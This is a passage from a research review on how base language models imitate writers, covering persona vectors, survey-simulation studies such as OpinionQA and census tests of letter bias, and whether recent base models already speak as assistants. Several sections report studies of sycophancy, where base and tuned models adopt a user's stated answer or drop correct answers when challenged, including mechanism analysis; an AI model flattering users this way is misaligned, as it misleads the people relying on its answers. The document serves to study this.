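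Larger models represent broader traits in a similar way. "Persona vectors" are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for them at successive points in the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B. The vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and those early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. Base models therefore represent some of a speaker's traits from very early in pre-training, though they might not keep those traits constant through a long text.

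Kang and colleagues measured how much of the range of human writing base models cover. They took conversations from Reddit and from two collections of chatbot logs, removed a message by a human, and had each model write eight replacements. They compared all the replacements with the real messages using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two sets of texts are indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. A model that wrote every message as the same average user would score lower, because it would leave out the unusual messages. This is evidence that base models can write in many voices, but because each replacement was a single message, it doesn't show that they can sustain one.

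The evidence on whether voices last is thinner and mixed. Kang and colleagues warn that base models may lose part of a speaker's state over a long context, such as the speaker's goal. They also note that when simulated people fill in personality questionnaires, their traits correlate more strongly than real people's do. A persona can therefore be too consistent, more like a stereotype than a person. In the road example, this would be like type A answering yes 99% of the time.

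Andreas gives an example of the opposite failure, in which a narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet remembers her always making it. Andreas generated this and the paper's other samples with text-davinci-002, a tuned model, so the example is little evidence about base models. A direct test would sample many long interviews from a base model, with some questions reversed to catch copying, and check whether the answers in each interview are as consistent as one person's.

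### Profiles, life stories and names

Much more work has tested the other prediction, that cues in the prompt should change the answers. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of real American voters. One of their three studies used the 2016 American National Election Study, an academic survey. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), which reuses the design, puts the original sample at about 2,400 respondents, each with answers to twelve interview questions. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict each of a respondent's answers from the other eleven, which they put in the prompt.

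*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) is largely critical of such answers but accepts that GPT-3 can be fairly well calibrated on this task, meaning that answers given a predicted probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The test favors the mixture view because a model that always wrote as the average voter would make the same prediction for everyone. But eleven answers from one survey reveal much more about a person than most prompts do.

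Moon and colleagues, in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), prompted models with life stories instead of lists of answers. They chose base models because they believe tuning suppresses most human diversity, and they tested the models on three Pew surveys. The life stories improved the match with respondents' opinion distributions by up to 18% and measures of consistency by up to 27%.

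In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), a base model also writes the life stories, by answering interview questions that start with the speaker's whole life story and go on to turning points, friends and partners. With each question, the model receives all the earlier questions and answers. The researchers use a second language model's judgments to reject inconsistent stories. In *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform built on this method, a model with the finished story in its prompt then answers multiple-choice questions about the speaker's demographic group. Researchers thus learn the speaker's demographic group after the story is written, instead of specifying it beforehand. The filtering helps produce usable respondents, but researchers can't tell from the remaining stories how consistent the base model would be without it.

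A short description, such as the group labels in OpinionQA, leaves most of the person unspecified, unlike a long story. Kang and colleagues point out that if a prompt gives only a few traits, two runs may produce people who differ in everything else. They do not count this as an error, since many different people share those traits. To keep the same person from one question to the next, the experimenter has to add each new detail to the prompt. Kang and colleagues also found that a few samples of someone's dialogue can tie a base model to a persona without any description.

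Prompts can also move a model away from the most common opinion. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, such as questions about urban legends. A model that wrote like the typical contributor would usget most of them wrong. Andreas reports that about 38% of models' answers were truthful with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included facts that would help with the test questions. But the professor's prompt also contained truthful sample answers and described the professor's aims, so the name alone may have had little effect. Even with that prompt, 42% of answers were untruthful, so choosing a better-informed writer only partly solved the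 problem.

Sometimes the subject and style of a text are enough to suggest its writer. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes giving the base version of GPT-4 a prompt that did not mention LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. The model still gave substantial probability only to authors who comment there. This is an anecdote about one prompt, but it shows why a researcher can't assume that a prompt is neutral because it has no name or demographic label.

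Knowledge is harder to control than opinion. Kang and colleagues report that base models have difficulty leaving out what a persona would not know. The models can reproduce many typical human errors, but usually make them less often than people do. A prompt may therefore produce the opinions of someone who left school at 15 along with knowledge that person would probably not have.

### Agreement with the user as a test case

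Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt a view or an answer because the user has stated it. It is a good test case because, on the mixture view, a base model has no user to please and is only continuing a text in which somebody has expressed an opinion. The model should therefore agree about as often as the next speaker in such texts does, which would be often in a forum for like-minded people and less often in a debate.

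The first results conflicted. In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models a user's biography and opinion, followed by a question with two possible answers. Large base models already tended to choose the answer that matched the user's opinion, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Perez and colleagues thought this made sense, because people who talk to each other online often hold similar views.

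The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist then ran one of the tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's models. The base models were at most slightly sycophantic, and only later tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The base model davinci gave the user's opinion an average probability of about 54%, compared with the 50% expected from a model unaffected by that opinion. The figures changed only a little when nostalgebraist matched the original prompt more closely or counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one.

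Newer base models fall between these results. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the tests by Perez and colleagues on three of them: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, the base of Tülu 3. The base models agreed with the user in 71 to 72% of their clear answers, and the finished tuned models did so in 92 to 94%. The researchers discarded answers that took no clear side, which could affect the figures for base models in particular, since a base model may go off topic instead of choosing a side.

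Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the model's own answer led B by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The added sentence reduces this lead by an amount they call the push, and B overtakes the model's own answer only if the push is larger than the original lead.

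Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and answer B 20%, while a tuned model gives them 95% and 1%. The log-odds favor the model's own answer over B by about 1.1 in the base model and 4.6 in the tuned model. A sentence in the prompt that shifts the log-odds by 2 toward B therefore makes B the more probable answer in the base model but not in the tuned one. Counting only changed answers would make the tuned model seem less open to influence, even though the sentence shifted the log-odds equally in both models.

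Yao and colleagues found that every base model they studied moved towards claims in the prompt, and moved further when the source was better. A professor's statement moved the models more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons for each family and dataset, and the direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect had little to do with the source, since mentioning an option without endorsing it produced between half and all of the professor's effect. This kind of repetition can make a mixture of voices look consistent.

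A further problem with base models is that it isn't clear who is making the claims in a prompt. In plain text, the person who writes "I think the answer is B" may also be the person who fills in the answer below, in which case choosing B would be consistency rather than flattery. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a base model with the statement "The answer is B" and avoided "I", because they regard the convention that "I" is the user as a product of post-training.

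The researchers found that a small set of attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, carry a stated answer forward in Llama 3.1 8B. To measure a head's effect, they replaced its output with its output from a run without the claim and calculated how far this restored the original answer, on a scale where 1 means completely. Seven of the ten strongest heads were the same in the base and tuned models. The tuned model's top ten heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model and 0.051 in the base model. Heads that retrieve answers in general had almost identical effects in both. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that the base model already has.

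Yao and colleagues tested whether models give way in conversation by letting each one answer, then replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models they could measure dropped a correct answer at most 20% of the time at every level of confidence, except that Qwen2.5 did so more often when its confidence was low. The released tuned models dropped more than half of the answers they had low confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. But when the reply named a different answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 adopted it about half the time, however confident it had been.

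The results in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) remain hard to reconcile with this view. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer in the prompt, on models that included some of those Yao and colleagues used. Four of the five base models switched from the right answer to the suggested one only 0.2 to 4% as many times as their tuned versions. Llama 3.1, for example, did so 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after tuning.

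Tuned models' larger leads can't explain this, because larger leads should make them switch less often, as Yao and colleagues found for claims in a single prompt. The prompts may be responsible, since Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same text as tuned ones. They also counted switches, and those counts depend on how many questions each model got right without the cue. Qwen2.5 was again the exception, as its base version switched more often than its tuned version. The researchers suggest this may be because its developers used earlier tuned models to filter and write some of its pre-training text.

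The mixture view is consistent with most of these results. A base model treats a claim as information about the text to come, gives somewhat more weight to a reliable source, and mostly does not back down when someone objects. But the view would also fit different results, since it allows agreement to be high or low depending on the document. Yao and colleagues found that wrapping the prompt in a chat template neither created nor removed the effects, which is slight evidence against a strong dependence on format. A stronger test would be to predict in advance how the model's agreement will differ when the same exchange appears in a friendly forum thread and in a formal debate.

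### Where the starting weights come from

The mixture formula needs starting weights but doesn't supply them. In the road example, the 80% for type A was an assumption. When the context contains almost no information about the writer, the obvious source for P(w | context) is how often each kind of writer appears in the training text. Defenders of the average-contributor prior can therefore argue that the mixture view depends on theirs. On their account, the model leans towards the most common writers in its training text until a cue arrives, and the mixture only describes what happens after that.

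Supporters of the mixture view can accept this and still deny that the starting weights are a voice. Nobody in the road example answers yes 74% of the time, and any one text comes from either type A or type B. The weights also lose influence quickly, since a single yes raises the probability of type A from 80% to 97%. They matter most for very short texts, such as the single letter that answers a survey question. The best-known evidence for an average writer comes from these short answers, where a mixture would look most like an average writer.

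Researchers can also take the weights for each type of person from a survey instead of the training text. Argyle and colleagues do this by giving the model profiles of real survey respondents, a method they call silicon sampling. If types A and B each made up half of the real town, a researcher would use equal numbers of A and B profiles and get yes 50% of the time instead of 74%.

This works only if the model imitates each type accurately. Suppose it had seen little text by type B and had them answer yes 30% of the time instead of 10%. The corrected figure would then be 60%, and reweighting the two types would not reveal the mistake. Life stories have a related weakness. Because a base model writes them, most are likely to reflect common kinds of writer, and *Anamnesis* includes a step that balances the stories to match the population under study.

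The mixture's weights in any actual base model are still largely unknown. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups of people the mixture over-represents or under-represents. The interviews that Grief-Albert and colleagues ran with base models offer one way to look for such groups, since the replies are in the model's own words. Andreas acknowledges that training text also includes passages that automated processes produced and others that nobody wrote with any particular intention, so some of a base model's output may imitate no one.

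## The view that its survey answers are nobody's opinions

If some of a base model's output imitates no one, its single-letter answers to survey questions are likely examples. A model might favor a letter because it labels the first option or because it is common in English. The distribution of its answers would then reflect this habit, and its resemblance to the opinions of Democrats or Catholics would not be evidence about the people who wrote the training text.

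Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner argue for this view in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (revised 2024). They applied OpinionQA's method to the US census, comparing the probabilities a model gives the answer letters with people's answers.

### Census questions for 43 models

The American Community Survey is a yearly questionnaire from the US Census Bureau. The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 edition, on subjects such as sex, age, schooling, health insurance, military service and income, and compared the answers of 43 models with those of about 3.2 million respondents. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and included base models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and GPT-3, and tuned models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4.

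The main measure was normalised entropy,

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k,

where pᵢ is the share of option i and k is the number of options. It is 0 when one option has everything and 1 when all options have equal shares. A 55/45 split has a normalised entropy of 0.99, and a 90/10 split has 0.47.

Real populations are evenly divided on some questions and nearly unanimous on others. Americans are split almost evenly between men and women, but most answer "no" when the census asks whether they gave birth in the past year. A given model's entropy, which measures how evenly its answers are spread, changed much less from question to question. It differed more between models and was higher in bigger ones. The researchers therefore suspected that the models were responding mainly to the questions' shared layout.

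### A preference for the letter A

To test this, they gave the models each question with its answers in different orders, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If a model responds only to the content, its average probability for A across all orders is 1/k, where k is the number of answers. They defined A-bias as the actual average minus 1/k. A model that gives A 80% on a two-option question, whichever answer A stands for, has an A-bias of 0.3. It seems to represent a population that is 80% male when "male" is listed first and 80% female when "female" is.

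All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. It was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

A further experiment shuffled the letters as well as the answers, so that B might label the first option. Models were biased towards particular letters on more questions than towards particular positions. The researchers guessed that models favoured A because many English sentences start with the word "A". When they replaced B with I, which starts even more sentences, the small models switched their preference to I. Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters, but the models then relied more on position.

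### What remains after shuffling

The researchers removed these biases by averaging each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a large sample of orders when a question had many options. The model that always gives A 80% then averages 50/50. A model with a real leaning would not. If it gave A 80% when A meant "yes" and 60% when A meant "no", it would average 60% "yes".

The base models had almost no remaining preference for any answer. Their normalised entropy was about 1 on every question, regardless of model size. They were as evenly split on whether someone had recently given birth as on the person's sex. This is a problem for both the average-contributor prior and the mixture view, because neither a typical writer nor a varied crowd of writers would report a recent birth half the time.

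Tuned models' answers varied more with the question, but tuning did not consistently bring them closer to the census. Only the larger models clearly improved. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The count for GPT-4 depends partly on the researchers' measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving probability to answers that hardly anyone chooses. Suppose 97% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 80%. The model is 17 percentage points from the people and 30 from an even split, but its divergence is 0.33 bits from the people and only 0.28 from the even split, so it would count as closer to even. The choice of measure doesn't affect the result for base models, whose answers were almost exactly even.

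The researchers also tried eight other prompts on the models with public weights, including an interview format and an instruction to answer as a member of an American household. The results were much the same.

They then had models fill in whole questionnaires, with the earlier answers included in the prompt, and trained a classifier to distinguish the results from questionnaires completed by real people. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, and at least 99% of the time with questions from the election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used. Models evidently do not reproduce a population without real respondents' answers to guide them. But the test doesn't rule out a consistent respondent behind each questionnaire, because a classifier could also succeed if the simulated population had the wrong mix of people, such as too many who had just given birth.

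### Why an even spread looks like agreement

A model with no views can score well on OpinionQA's measure. On a question with two options, the score is 1 minus the difference between the model's and the group's shares for either option. A model that has no view and splits 50/50 scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 against a group that splits 55/45, and 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 against one that splits 90/10, so it appears to agree much more with the first group. The table adds a model that leans towards "yes".

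| Group's answers (yes/no) | Group's normalised entropy | Score of a 50/50 model | Score of an 80/20 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 45/55 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10/90 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The 50/50 model gets the same score against a group that is 90% in favor as against one that is 90% opposed. Its score reflects how divided a group is but not which side it favors. The 80/20 model scores 0.90 against the first group and 0.30 against the second.

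An even spread across the answer options does well on real surveys too. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that it was an average of 0.547 steps from the public's answers on 59 four-option questions from one of the Pew polls in OpinionQA, which gives a score of 1 − 0.547/3, or about 0.82. The base models in OpinionQA scored about 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the group, though on a larger set of questions.

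### OpinionQA's groups reconsidered

Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated how evenly each group's answers to the same Pew surveys were spread across the options. Among the income, ideology and religious groups, those four had the most evenly spread answers.

The explanation also applies to the groups the models matched worst. Among age groups, people over 65 had answers spread least evenly across the options, as did widowed people among marital groups. In OpinionQA, davinci scored 0.777 for widowed people and 0.795 for people who had never married.

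On this view, it is no longer puzzling that a model trained largely on educated people's writing gives answers resembling those of the poor. The view may also explain why base models favored the "Refused" option so much more than people do, since an even spread over four answers and "Refused" would give each 20%. It also fits the way the group a model most resembles changes from topic to topic, because the group most divided on guns need not be the most divided on religion.

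However, the researchers did not rerun OpinionQA's own models on the Pew questions. The 43 models they tested included none of AI21's, and running OpenAI's on these surveys would have cost too much. The explanation therefore relies on how evenly the groups answered and on how other models behaved. In most of those models, the groups with the most even answers had the highest scores, especially after averaging over orders. Before averaging, the exceptions were three large tuned models: Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct.

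### What OpinionQA's shuffled test can settle

Santurkar and colleagues had already shuffled the options and found that the models still matched the same groups, which a defender of OpinionQA could cite in reply. But they used only one random order for each question, the same for every model, so a preference for A could still distort the answer to any one question, although the distortions would partly cancel over 1,498 questions. More seriously, an even spread of answers stays even in any order, so a model without opinions would also keep matching the same groups.

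The shuffled scores give the critics some support, because much of the difference between the four base models seems to have come from the order of the options. For people with incomes under $30,000, the models' scores ranged from 0.801 to 0.833 with the original order, but only from 0.811 to 0.823 with shuffled options. For people with incomes of $100,000 or more, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 0.030 to 0.008.

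For the tuned models, the same test supports OpinionQA. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people after tuning could be another effect of letter and order bias. Shuffling should then have weakened the shift, but text-davinci-003's lead for liberals over conservatives grew from 0.038 to 0.047, and text-davinci-002's from 0.019 to 0.041. An even spread of answers also doesn't explain why text-davinci-003 matched liberals best, since moderates had the most even answers. The case that the answers are nobody's opinions is therefore much stronger for the base models than for OpenAI's tuned ones.

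### Facts about people and opinions

Another reply is that census questions are a poor test of opinions. A prompt that asks for "this person's" sex without describing anyone has no right answer, and a model could give uninformative answers to it while still leaning one way on gun control.

The researchers anticipated this and repeated the analysis on opinion surveys, using the roughly 1,500 Pew questions from OpinionQA and about 2,300 questions from two international surveys. The answers of every model they tested were closer to an even spread than to those of any of the 60 American groups or 60 national populations. They measured closeness with the scores from the original opinion studies, so the result can't be due to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

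A supporter of the mixture view might instead argue that the prompt resembled the wrong kind of text. Questions with lettered options often come from exams, where the next letter depends on an answer key. If a question has no correct answer, it may be sensible to predict each letter about equally often. The model would then be imitating an exam paper rather than a respondent, and its answers would be weak evidence about the people it can imitate. But the interview format should have suggested a respondent, and it produced much the same result, although it still included lettered options.

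### Letters and written answers

If answer letters are a poor measure, a model's written answers should sometimes disagree with them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C*, using six tuned models and 414 of OpinionQA's questions. They compared the most probable answer letter at the first token with the answer the model then wrote. For instance, a model might give C a higher probability than the other letters, but begin its reply with "Sure" and then choose A. The researchers trained a classifier to sort the written replies into the answer options, and it was 99% accurate on test examples.

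The first-token answer and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The rate fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused some of the mismatches, since the smallest model declined to answer as many as 51.4% of the questions in writing, but many had other causes. When the options changed order, written answers were more stable than first-token answers in five of the six models.

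The letter could even come from an example in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried one of OpinionQA's alternative prompts, which shows a dummy question followed by "Answer: C". By the first-token method, the largest Llama 2 chat model's answer was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

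These results don't automatically apply to base models, which rarely open with "Sure" or refuse to answer for safety reasons. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) is more relevant. It uses the same census survey, but the model reads descriptions of individual people and predicts something about each of them. Base models' letter probabilities consistently overstated the uncertainty, while tuned models' probabilities were overconfident. A base model may therefore be able to predict more than an even spread over the letters suggests.

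### Response biases unlike people's

Survey respondents have response biases too, so a model that prefers certain options could still be imitating people. In written surveys, people tend to favor options near the top of the list, which looks a little like A-bias. However, the models in the census study often favored A even when it labelled a later option.

For a broader comparison in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote 2,578 pairs of questions based on OpinionQA's and sampled 50 answers to each question from nine models. Some pairs differed in ways that shift people's answers, such as asking whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". Others differed only by misspellings, which people ignore. A model that imitates respondents should change its answers in response to the first kind of difference but not the second.

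No model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted to misspellings. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest, but misspellings still changed its answers significantly in three of the five sets of questions. The chat versions of Llama 2 were less affected than the base models by changes that sway people, but more affected by misspellings. Where misspellings had a significant effect on both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat model.

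People are also harder to sway when they are sure of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues found no such relationship in seven of the nine models, and only a weak one in the largest Llama 2 base model and a version of GPT-3.5. They took the direction of each human bias from earlier research and did not ask people the altered questions, so the study does not show how much the effects differ in size between people and models. Still, the most human-like model in the study was a base model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the letters base models choose are only noise.

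Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. People tend to agree with survey statements, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering in English lean towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction depends on the model, with some tuned and reasoning models strongly favoring "yes" and others "no".

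### Tests on newer models

More recent models still show letter and order biases. *RBCorr* (2026) finds them in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, though larger and tuned versions usually spread their answers over the labels more evenly than smaller and base ones. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used OpinionQA's questions about gender and found order effects in all three models it tested. With some orders, two of the models gave nearly the same response to every question.

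The favored position also varies. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small tuned model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length, and the model favored later options. Correcting only for a preference for A would therefore not be enough.

Grief-Albert and colleagues give the most direct comparison of recent base and tuned models that answer by letter. They tested matched versions of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the Pew questions. The base version was closer than the tuned version to people's answers at every size. The 8-billion-parameter base model came closest, while the 14-billion-parameter one was only about as close as an even spread across the answer options. The researchers saw signs of position bias at that size and chose free-text answers for their main study. In free text, base models were closer to people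 than an even spread was in 20 of 21 comparisons, but in only 11 of 21 on a measure that gives no credit for near misses.

Larger base models can also express some of a group's views through answer letters when the prompt names the group. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on OpinionQA questions for 22 groups. An even spread across the answers, which uses no information about the group, was on average 0.178 away from the group's real answers. A fresh sample of people, which is about as close as a survey could get, was 0.031 away. With the most successful prompt, Llama 2 7B was 0.173 away, which closed about 3% of the gap between those two benchmarks, and Llama 3 70B was 0.138 away, which closed about 27%.

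These gains depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt told Llama 3 70B to answer as if it belonged to the group, its distance rose to 0.209, worse than an even spread. Suh and colleagues then trained the models on real survey results, and the distances fell to between 0.094 and 0.106, even on polls outside the training data. The letters can therefore reflect a group's opinions fairly well after such training. Before the training, most of the gap remained even in the best case, so the letters alone are weak evidence about whose opinions a base model has learned.

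## The view that recent base models already speak partly as an assistant

OpenAI and AI21 Labs trained the base models in OpinionQA before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Newer base models learn from a great deal of text by and about chatbots, and some developers add instructions with model answers near the end of pre-training. On this view, the Assistant is already one of a base model's voices before post-training begins.

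The claim that recent base models already speak partly as an assistant could mean that they play an AI assistant well when the prompt sets up a conversation with one. It could also mean that they write in an assistant's voice when the prompt reveals little about the writer, which would make the Assistant part of their default voice. There is good evidence that base models can play an assistant, but much less evidence that they do so by default, because most experiments use prompts that mention an assistant.

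### A character with few details

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations to get a base model to act as an assistant. Hardly any such assistants existed then, so the training text contained few examples of how one talks. The model had to infer the character from the prompt and from whatever resembled it in the training text, presumably fictional robots and helpful people.

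nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that this left the character badly underspecified. Most text has a real person behind it, whose traits a base model can infer. The sample conversations had only researchers making up lines for an imaginary machine. They established that the assistant was helpful and polite, but not what it cared about or why it wanted to talk to people.

A reply to *the void* compares the model's task to co-writing a dialogue in which one character is an alien called a "xyzzy". The writer may know the climate of the xyzzy's planet and some of its usual sayings, but not its favorite video games, and so has to make something up and build on it. According to *alignment fine tuning is character writing*, base models tend to fill such gaps with crude stereotypes. It describes an attempt to get a model to play a character from a story. A short description wasn't enough,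 but with the whole story in the prompt, the model could answer as the character even on subjects far from the plot.

After ChatGPT's release, people posted its replies and wrote about its habits online, so later base models could learn what an AI assistant is like from existing ones, including traits that nobody had deliberately chosen. Bill Yuchen Lin, who built a demonstration that lets people chat with base models, noticed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B "often thinks it is built by OpenAI". That would be the most likely answer if the chatbots in its training text mostly named OpenAI as their maker. This is an anecdote without figures. The demonstration also uses the prompt to set up an assistant, so it shows what the model has learned about assistants, not how often it writes as one.

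Researchers disagree about how much such text matters. In a reply to nostalgebraist, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic doubts that writing about the dangers of AI has much effect on finished assistants. Hubinger suggests that if a model had only a good persona and a bad one, such writing might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, or about fourfold, but post-training would have a much larger effect. This objection doesn't apply to base models, which have had no post-training and so would keep the full shift.

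According to another reply to *the void*, comparisons between base and tuned models become confusing once the training text extends past about late 2023. Reinforcement learning might have trained an early chatbot to flatter its users, and a later base model could then learn to do the same from that chatbot's published replies. This might partly explain why the recent base models Yang and colleagues tested agreed with the user more often than the older davinci did. But it can't be the only cause of sycophancy in base models, because Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in ones that predate ChatGPT.

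### How much of the web chatbots have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share is growing faster each year. Programs that detect AI text also flag some human writing, so the paper corrects for its detector's errors. The uncorrected results showed substantially more AI text than the final estimate, even for the years before commercial chatbots.

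The share in a base model's training text is probably much lower, because developers combine web pages from many years with books, code and other sources. If a fifth of a collection's pages came from a crawl like the August 2026 one and the rest predated chatbots, about 5% of them would contain AI text. Filtering could raise or lower that figure.

Most of these pages are also unlikely to be conversations. A product description that ChatGPT wrote has ChatGPT's style, but it reads as if a shop were speaking. Such pages could make a base model write more like an assistant without making it call itself one. *mode collapse*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes an effect like this. Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few very likely answers, and it usually results from post-training. According to Branwen, even models without reinforcement learning from human feedback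 end up imitating ChatGPT's mode collapse, because ChatGPT's text is so widespread and because companies use ChatGPT to produce and rewrite training data for competing models.

### Instructions in the last stage of pre-training

Many developers end pre-training with a shorter stage, called midtraining, on text chosen or generated to improve particular abilities. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 improved significantly on many tests after such a stage. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the pool of text for OLMo 2's midtraining included 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks reworded as instructions.

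*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full contents of the successor's midtraining mix, which has about 100 billion tokens. The table groups them by type.

| Type of text | Share of the mix | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% | Selected pages from Common Crawl and a science-heavy crawl |
| Code | 20.0% | Half from public code collections, half synthetic |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | Synthetic problems, solutions and rewritten web pages |
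| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Synthetic, partly based on Reddit and Wikipedia |
| Reasoning | 8.3% | Step-by-step reasoning, much of it by other AI models |
| Instructions | 6.1% | FLAN and example conversations from Tülu 3 |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% | High-quality documents |

The developers label 57.5% of the mix as synthetic. They included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, and they judged candidate mixes partly by fine-tuning the resulting models and testing them. The Tülu 3 conversations alone came to 1.1 billion tokens. This is more than the 0.65 billion Šekrst estimated for all of OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, but a tiny fraction of the 5.9 trillion in OLMo 3's main pre-training stage.

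OLMo 3's developers still call the result a base model because they had not yet begun the separate stages that make it an assistant. But the same conversations can count as pre-training or post-training data, depending on when a developer uses them. If a developer doesn't publish its training data, outsiders can't tell how much of the assistant's voice came from the web and how much the developer added.

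Instruction data can apparently teach a model to follow instructions without teaching it to talk about itself as an AI. FLAN's tasks, such as translating a sentence or classifying a review, often have short answers with no recognisable speaker. The smallest OLMo 2 model finished its pre-training on a sample from the pool that included FLAN, yet the OLMo 2 base model of that size hardly ever spoke of itself as an AI in Šekrst's tests.

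### Base models cast as assistants

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although researchers long assumed that models learned to do this in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They always took the most probable next token and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their tuned versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

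Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained mostly on web pages collected before November 2022. It also refused about half the requests, but its refusals were usually short and blunt, while its tuned version gave long, moralising explanations.

The models also differed internally. Kissane and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activity of the base Qwen and Gemma models almost eliminated their refusals, as it does in tuned models, but it didn't work for base LLaMA 1. The newer base models seem to refuse much as finished assistants do, which we would expect if they had learned from chatbot transcripts. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker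 model that sometimes just repeated the request, so the difference may have another cause.

In a further test reported in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, whose training text (the Pile) predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers only "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also included a sentence describing a polite and helpful AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims that it hadn't understood or couldn't help. Refusal alone is therefore not evidence of ChatGPT's influence. People called assistants in the training text also decline improper requests, and one commenter observes that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

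Commenters also doubted that the newer models were base models in the ordinary sense. They pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data, and that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was trained on instruction data and on text generated by earlier Qwen models. Qwen 1.5 may have had similar training data, since its base version worked well with its chat template. The base version of Gemma 2, by contrast, mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the template.

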